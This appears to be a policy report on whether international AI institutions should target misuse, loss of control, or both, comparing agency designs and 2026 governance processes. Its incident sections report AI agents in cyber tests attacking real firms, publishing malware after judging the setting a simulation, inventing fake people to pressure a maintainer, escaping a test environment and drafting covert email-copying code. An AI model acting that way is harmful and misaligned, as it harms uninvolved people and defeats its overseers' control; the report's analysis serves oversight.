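Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner who considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, is defending a law that covers more than misuse. She told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks, and she pointed out that the Act makes developers assess risks continuously and maintain safety mechanisms (reported in Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

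The European Commission is also using these powers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that the Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, along with guidance on outside evaluation. Virkkunen cited incidents in which developers could not control their own services. She named biological weapons and terrorists' access to advanced models as future dangers.

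The Act is therefore a precedent for covering both dangers in one law, but it is a limited substitute for an international body. It exempts military systems completely and generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although the EU's code for general-purpose models calls for developers to manage risks earlier than that. The Commission can question a Chinese company that sells in Europe, but it has little power over a laboratory that doesn't. Virkkunen warned that competition is now so intense that companies may release products without enough testing, and one region's law cannot remove that pressure.

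### What would have caught the 2026 incidents?

The summer's other breaches provide a fair test for both sides, because they took place at some of the best-resourced organisations in the field.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar, and within a day it had found three incidents in six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, the models have to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

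The models behaved differently once they had reached real systems:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In every run it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year 2026.
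- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also admits that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. The company has an interest in the milder interpretation, and it planned a review by METR.

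On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems, and they contained the incident within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

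In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, a human volunteer, into approving the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

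AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not escaped from anything in this case. Some faulty instructions led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had never told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt for the developers. A stunt is unlikely, because reporting the episode hurt AISI's own reputation.

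Google's Gemini model also got into three companies' systems in May during Irregular's exercises. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped each time it recognised a real company. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it did not need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

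Meta learned from Irregular that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company, and confirmed this on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that the model also changed the company's internal system. A person familiar with the matter told Gold that tests have to become more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for mistakes.

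The table compares the incidents with the controls that a misuse body would rely on.

| Incident | Misuse filters, if switched on | Checks on customers | Defences of the target | How the developer or tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would have blocked the attacks, according to Anthropic | No use | Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing | Review of old test records |
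| AISI | Would probably have blocked the attacks | No use | The maintainer rejected the code | General security monitoring |
| Google | Unclear | No use | Failed at all three companies | Notice from Irregular |
| Meta | Unclear | No use | Failed | Notice from Irregular |

Customer checks would not have helped because the testers were the only users. Protecting the models' weights from theft would not have helped either, because the weights stayed where they were. A limit on chips would have made no difference to exercises this small. Nobody had ordered an attack, so there would have been nobody to punish under a treaty against AI cyberattacks.

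Misuse filters can apply even when no user intends harm, because they inspect what a model does and not who asked for it. But Anthropic and AISI had deliberately disabled them for testing, to measure how much damage a criminal could do with the model after getting past them. A body built against misuse would ask for more such tests, so unless it also had rules on containment, it would create more chances for agents with disabled safeguards to reach a real system by mistake.

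Safeguards against misuse may also have side effects on a model's behaviour. Hindustan Times describes an OpenAI agent that wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI, which disclosed this on 18 November, suspects the cause was training meant to make models resist hidden instructions planted by attackers.

The sceptics are right about the targets' defences. Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, and better passwords and closer monitoring would probably have kept most of them out. Security software automatically removed Mythos 5's package from the public site. But defences have to be stronger than those that would stop a human working alone. Suppose a defence fails once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who tries 100 targets has about a 10% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). An agent that attacked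 all 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned would almost certainly get into at least one. A criminal using the same model could try just as many, so this is a reason for stronger defences everywhere, whether the danger is misuse or loss of control.

The sceptics' case is weakest on how the incidents began. One contractor's faulty set-up led models from three of the world's largest developers into outside systems, and the contractor and the developers missed it for weeks or months. An inspector who checked whether the test machines could reach the internet would have found the fault before any attack. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for and find its own incidents, which is an argument for a duty to report accidents. Google's silence suggests that this duty should not depend on a company's own judgement of whether its safeguards worked.

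### When a government keeps every promise

Even if Britain had signed a treaty against AI misuse by July 2026, declared its chips, vetted customers, protected model weights and punished hackers, the agents of its own AI Security Institute (AISI) would still have attacked strangers. AISI was also following common practice. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

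The due diligence standard for private companies' accidents would not protect Britain either. Because AISI is part of the government, Britain could be responsible for the agents' actions even if it had taken reasonable care. A misuse treaty would not give a victim any more help, because there was no deliberate attack.

A small change in the treaty's wording would close part of this gap. The treaty could define a reportable incident as any attempt by an AI system to enter or tamper with another party's systems without permission, whether or not it succeeds and whatever the motive. Under that definition, AISI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have had to report. States could judge intent later, when they had better evidence.

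### How controls compare against three harms

The ratings below are this report's own, based on the published proposals and the incidents of 2026. "High" means the control would stop or reveal many cases by itself, "some" means it helps under certain conditions, and "low" means it does little.

| Control | Misuse by a state | Misuse by criminals | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and training | Some: slows states that import chips | Low: criminals can rent chips or use existing models | Some: fewer very capable models, but no protection from those under the limit |
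| Protection of weights | Some: stops theft, but not use of a state's own model | High: forces criminals to go through the developer | Some: also makes it harder for a model to copy itself |
| Checks on customers | Low: a state can use front companies or its own model | Some: works only for models that companies host | Low: a developer's own agents are not customers |
| Misuse filters | Low: a state can remove them from its own models | Some: attackers look for ways round them | Some: works unless testers switch them off |
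| Ban on named attacks, with sanctions | Some: if the victim can identify the attacker | Some: through national police and courts | Low: there may be nobody to deter |
| Better defences at likely targets | Some: a state can spend more on getting in | High: most criminals look for easy targets | High today: agents in the 2026 tests mostly used basic methods |
| Containment of tests and training | Low: the state wants the system to reach its target | Low: the attack comes after release | High: would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents |
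| Incident reports whatever the motive | Low: attackers can lie | Some: warns other targets | High: exposes faults that several developers share |
| Emergency shutdown | Low: the attacking state would refuse | Some: works on hosted systems | High: if someone knows where the agents are running |
| Safety cases | Low: a state may want a dangerous model | Some: if they cover resistance to abuse | Some: as good as the evidence behind them |

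Two ratings depend heavily on the current state of the technology. Defences at likely targets rate "high" against loss of control because the agents that reached outside systems in these tests mostly used simple methods. But OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, and if such methods become typical, ordinary defences will help much less. Shutdown rates "high" because in 2026 the developers owned or rented the machines their agents ran on. An agent that could keep itself running on other people's computers would be much harder to shut down.

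The table partly supports the sceptics, since several of the controls meant for misuse also help against loss of control. But a misuse-only body would have least reason to adopt containment and reports that don't depend on motive, the measures that would have worked best on the 2026 incidents at their source.

### Would a body against loss of control also stop misuse?

An institution built only against loss of control would leave a gap at least as wide. Suppose an intelligence service orders a model to shut down a neighbour's power grid, and the model follows its instructions and stops when told to. Inspectors checking only for loss of control would find a reliable system, sound monitoring and an accurate safety case, and would have no grounds to object. The attack succeeds partly because the developers did good safety work, since a commander can use a weapon more confidently if it reliably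 follows orders.

Criminals would cause a similar problem. If one customer in 10,000 wants to commit a crime, a model with a million customers serves 100 criminals, and it will help them all if it simply obeys its users. A developer could make its model refuse harmful requests, but the body would have to require this and test for it, and it would then already be working against misuse.

Some measures against loss of control would also protect against misuse. Inspectors who confirmed that a training site was closed off from the internet would make the model harder to steal, because thieves need a way to get in and to get the model out. An emergency team could cut off a criminal's agents as easily as escaped ones if a cooperative company hosted them. The bans on superintelligence that Miotti and MIRI's researchers propose would also prevent its misuse, but they would leave today's models available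 to hackers.

Open-weight models best illustrate the difference between misuse and loss of control. A developer could show that its model never tried to leave a test environment, then publish the weights. A criminal could then download them and remove the safeguards in an afternoon. An American testing programme already has this gap. In August the Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary cybersecurity tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

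## One agency or several?

If an institution designed to prevent misuse does not also address loss of control, or the reverse, states have to work on both. They could give both jobs to a single agency, create a separate organisation for each, or rely on existing talks, networks and pledges.

### Three designs

A single agency could copy the IAEA, which combines two similar jobs. Its Department of Safeguards runs inspections, and its Department of Nuclear Safety and Security writes safety standards and sends experts to review power plants. Countries that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept the safeguards inspectors, but they choose whether to invite most of the safety reviewers. An AI agency could likewise have a security department to count chips and investigate deliberate harm, and a safety department to judge safety cases, collect incident reports and run the emergency team.

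States could also found separate security and safety bodies, with written rules on what data they exchange. Nuclear power has a similar arrangement. In 1989, after Chernobyl, plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which reviews its members' plants and keeps the results confidential. An AI security body might share its chip register so that the safety body knows who could train a frontier model. The safety body would share information in return only if it found signs of a deliberate attack or concealment.

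In the third design nobody is in charge. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a collection of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI governance to develop this way, as climate policy did with its treaties, scientific panel, funds and groups of cities. They see three advantages:

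- Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time.
- Each can choose its own members, so a small group can move ahead on a subject that would divide the whole UN.
- States can make progress through non-binding agreements without waiting for a treaty.

They also warn of gaps and duplicated work, because nobody coordinates the institutions, and of forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one institution turns to another or founds a rival.

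In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp had weighed the same choice. Looking at other international regimes, they concluded that a central body would be more efficient and carry more political weight, but might be slow and brittle. Strict rules could also deter states from joining. They thought the result would depend on the exact design, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

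### How the designs compare

Preventing misuse and preventing loss of control need different secrecy rules, so security staff and safety staff would often disagree about whom to warn after an AI system escapes. A single director could settle the disagreement quickly. But developers would know that the director could also order their files opened, so they would be less likely to trust a promise of confidentiality.

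The developer in the earlier example expects to lose $10 million by staying silent about an incident. Suppose that reporting it costs $5 million in bad publicity, plus another $100 million if the report reaches the security side and leads to an accusation. The developer will report only if it thinks the chance of that is below 5%, because 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10. A safety department would struggle to convince developers that the chance is that low when its security colleagues work for the same director. A separate organisation, with its own computers and a treaty that forbids most transfers, might manage it. The loose design can fail the same test if a developer has to report to several bodies. If three bodies each have an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

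If the agencies are separate, a government could present an attack as an accident and use the safety body's confidentiality to conceal it. The duty to pass on signs of intent is meant to prevent this, but developers would need to know in advance exactly what triggers it.

In a single agency, a dispute with one department can also disrupt work with the other. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025 after a finding about safeguards, but the agency also advises on reactor safety, and Iran has a working nuclear power plant at Bushehr. If separate organisations handled safeguards and safety, a state in a dispute over inspections could still get safety advice.

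Two agencies would visit some of the same data centres. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, both inspect plants in the EU, and in 1992 they agreed to share equipment and divide the work. Two AI agencies would overlap less, because counting chips requires access to the machine halls, while checking containment mostly requires test logs and conversations with staff. The agencies could share the register and the security clearance for the building but send separate teams.

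Loose arrangements are the quickest to set up. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than three years after Eisenhower proposed it. The Paris Call came less than five months after leaders and AI executives discussed the subject at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). But in an emergency, a hospital that finds unknown agents in its network cannot tell whether it needs the safety people or the security people. One 24-hour telephone desk could solve this whether there are two organisations or one agency.

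Governments or developers could capture an international AI institution. A single agency depends on a few large contributors, and one of them can weaken all its work by leaving, as the United States did when it withdrew from the World Health Organization. A safety body depends more on developers' goodwill. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has the same weakness, because its members are the operators it reviews.

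Capture is also more likely when an agency has to promote a technology as well as control it. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly for this reason. The IAEA still has both tasks, and *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI governance can learn from that. It cites a study by Matthew Fuhrmann that found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This doesn't prove that the help was the cause, since countries that want a bomb may also ask for more help.

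Forum shopping is already possible. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, and a company that finds one set of promises inconvenient can point to its record on the other. With two official bodies, the danger would be in incidents that could fall under either. A developer whose weights were stolen might describe the theft as a containment failure to get the safety body's confidentiality.

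| Test | One agency, two departments | Two bodies that exchange data | Loose set of processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clashing rules of secrecy | The director can settle them | The founding treaties must settle them in advance | Nobody can settle them |
| Developers' willingness to report | Low, unless the departments keep separate files | High, if the safety body cannot punish | Varies with the forum |
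| Duplicated inspection | Least | Some | Most, once several bodies start inspecting |
| Speed | Slow to found, quick in a crisis | Slow to found, quick with a shared desk | Quick to start, slow in a crisis |
| Capture | Large states have one target | Developers may influence the safety body | Companies can choose their own evaluators |
| Forum shopping | Hardest | Possible at the boundary | Easiest |

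If safety evidence matters most, two bodies with a shared incident desk look best, because developers hold nearly all of that evidence. If states agreed mainly on a cap or a ban, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have less to learn from developers, and a single agency would be simpler.

### What is forming in late 2026

No government has founded either kind of agency. The loose set of institutions is growing quickly, and most of them cover both misuse and loss of control, at least officially.

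The UN pairs its scientific panel with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do about the evidence. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July. Neither body deals with military AI, so a large part of misuse by states falls outside their work. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the creation of both as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to give them more power would be a review next year or in 2028.

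The Security Council does deal with war. Its briefing on 23 September was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of more capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France called the meeting and justified it mainly by misuse, arguing that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Council also has a precedent for addressing harm that nobody intended, having declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security in 2014. It can bind every state, as it did in 2004 when it ordered governments to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But the United States or China could veto any such resolution on AI.

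The speakers had different fears. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio added a third danger, the concentration of power, to misuse and loss of control. Hugging Face's Delangue thought the greatest risk was the gap between the few companies and countries with powerful AI and everyone else. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did. A body that restricted access to such records to prevent misuse would widen that gap.

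The Paris Call's text, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is the most detailed. Its testing framework singles out cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons under misuse, and treats loss of control as one of the risks of growing autonomy. Signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and policymakers will give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promise to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use, but only for operations "within their control".

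Many of the promises are soft. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing arrangements. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they don't promise to create one.

Nine states and nine companies had signed by 9 November. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission supported the separate call by Finland and Norway by then.

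On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the outcome as a political appeal, not an agreement. Guterres wants compatible national approaches, independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. His envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. The summit did not cover military AI.

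Guterres also proposed a fund of about $3 billion, for which he has no donors yet, to help countries build their own AI capacity. A body that ran such a fund would take on the IAEA's double task of promoting a technology and controlling it. But low-income countries do need the help. Gill cited figures showing that they have six incident response teams while rich countries have 500, so an emergency centre that waited for national teams to call would hear little from the poorest countries.

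The network of AI security institutes does the most technical work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. The members met in Seoul in July and have finished their first joint guide to testing. The network dropped "Safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that doesn't commit it to focusing on either misuse or loss of control. What each institute looks for still depends on its government.

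| Process | Main work | Danger covered | American and Chinese involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Evidence and discussion | Both, outside the armed forces | Open to both |
| Security Council | Briefings, with power to bind states | Both | Both hold a veto |
| Paris Call | Voluntary pledges by states and developers | Both | Neither government has signed |
| Bridgetown appeal | Talks on a common framework | Both, outside the armed forces | No known commitment from either |
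| Network of institutes | Common testing methods | Depends on each institute | The United States is a member, China is not |
| US-China channel | Warnings about incidents | Mainly loss of control | Both |
| White House Accord | Company controls and auditors | Both | American companies only |

None of these processes can inspect a laboratory on its own authority, and none has a team that could stop an escaped AI agent. For now, giving one of them either capability would help more than creating additional processes.

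### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He said the United States "won't allow that to happen", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He conceded that the technology had some bad elements, which needed careful management. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned the Security Council in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

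The administration gave its reasons in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, where it complained that many international efforts promote burdensome rules and are open to Chinese influence, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It would rather set standards in practice by selling American chips, models and software around the world.

The United States does cooperate when it can choose its partners. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine others, including India, Japan and Britain, to protect sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The declaration is motivated mostly by concern about misuse, and partly by rivalry. At home, the United States relies on the voluntary accord signed by AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the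 companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

China presents itself as the supporter of common rules. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a Shanghai conference in July. At APEC he urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI security risks.

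Beijing gives up little by offering its support while Washington refuses. China has not signed the Paris Call either, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how much the pledges can achieve without the two leading AI powers. The real test of China's position would be whether it accepts outside inspectors, and Chatham House doubts that it could. The two governments may therefore differ less in practice than in their speeches.

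### What could work without the United States?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives some idea of what an AI agency could do without the United States. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed but did not ratify it. Its organisation in Vienna still runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests, but it cannot send inspectors anywhere until the treaty takes effect. An AI agency without the United States could collect public signs of runaway agents, as Bollinger and colleagues suggest, and inspect its members' data centres. But it could not enter an American laboratory, and it would lack the American money and data that the Vienna organisation has.

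A security body would lose most of its purpose if the country with the leading developers did not join. Other states would be unlikely to accept limits on chips and training that did not apply to that country, and China would not accept them alone.

A safety body could do more, because American companies can take part when their government does not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, signed the Paris Call. They could report incidents to a safety body and let it review their safety cases, as long as Washington tolerated this. The brief block on British testing in the autumn showed that Washington might not.

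States outside the United States could also use access to their markets as leverage. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of market access. At a conference in New York in September, the Californian state senator Jerry McNerney defended strict local rules. According to El Cronista's *UN*, the reasoning is that frontier models cost too much to train one for each country, so companies will follow the strictest law everywhere. But companies could instead withhold their models, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a Llama model out of the EU, blaming unclear regulation. The United States could also retaliate. In 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he disliked.

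Market rules that apply only to the product on sale would have missed the summer's breaches, which happened in testing. The rules would have to cover the developer's conduct everywhere, for example by requiring proof that it contains models it has not yet released. Small states could ask for something simpler. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants any government that buys an AI service to have the right to cut it off. That would protect Barbados from a product it had bought, but not from an agent that arrived from abroad without its permission.

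### What should come first?

Amodei told the Security Council that countries could cooperate in three areas. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying states' commitments. The third was common standards for testing against misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter for global security.

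This sequence has the advantage of starting with a rule that requires no state to give up anything it admits to wanting. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, whatever tools a state uses to develop them, so the new ban would mainly lead governments to tighten their own laws and their supervision of developers. It would also cover only misuse. States could choose an equally narrow first rule against loss of control, such as a ban on testing a model with its hacking safeguards off while it has a route to the internet. No government would lose an advantage by accepting that rule, and the summer's incidents have shown the need for it.

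Incident reporting could come first instead. Altman, Bengio and Delangue all asked the Council for it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that detecting and sharing incidents is where international action might be achievable, since most other rules can stay national. Reporting would also improve every later step, because negotiators would know which failures are common. But a voluntary scheme may stay voluntary, and states would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

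In 1967 the two largest powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, submitted identical drafts of the NPT, and other countries then negotiated changes. Washington and Beijing could start the same way, building on their incident channel, but a text written by two governments might protect them from each other but do little for Australia or Barbados.

Guterres's plan resembles the ozone treaties, in which states agreed on a general framework in 1985 and added binding limits in 1987. That worked partly because only a few companies made the chemicals, just as only a few make frontier models. But it also helped that substitutes for the chemicals were being developed and that the American government wanted the limits.

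Verification will take longest, whichever part comes first, so early bans would rest on trust, as the ban on biological weapons does. Incident reporting can start sooner, and governments will soon have chances to discuss it. According to Biometric Update, the General Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue follows in May 2027. Libnanews reports that Britain wants to put AI at the forefront of its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. On 1 December several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, but they did not say which part should come first.

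This timing favours founding the safety body before the security body, since the safety body needs less from Washington and can begin with companies that have already made promises. States might then lose interest in creating the security body, which is harder. The founding rules would also need to settle what information the safety body may never share with a later security body, because a developer deciding whether to report an accident in 2027 will want to know who could read the report in 2032.
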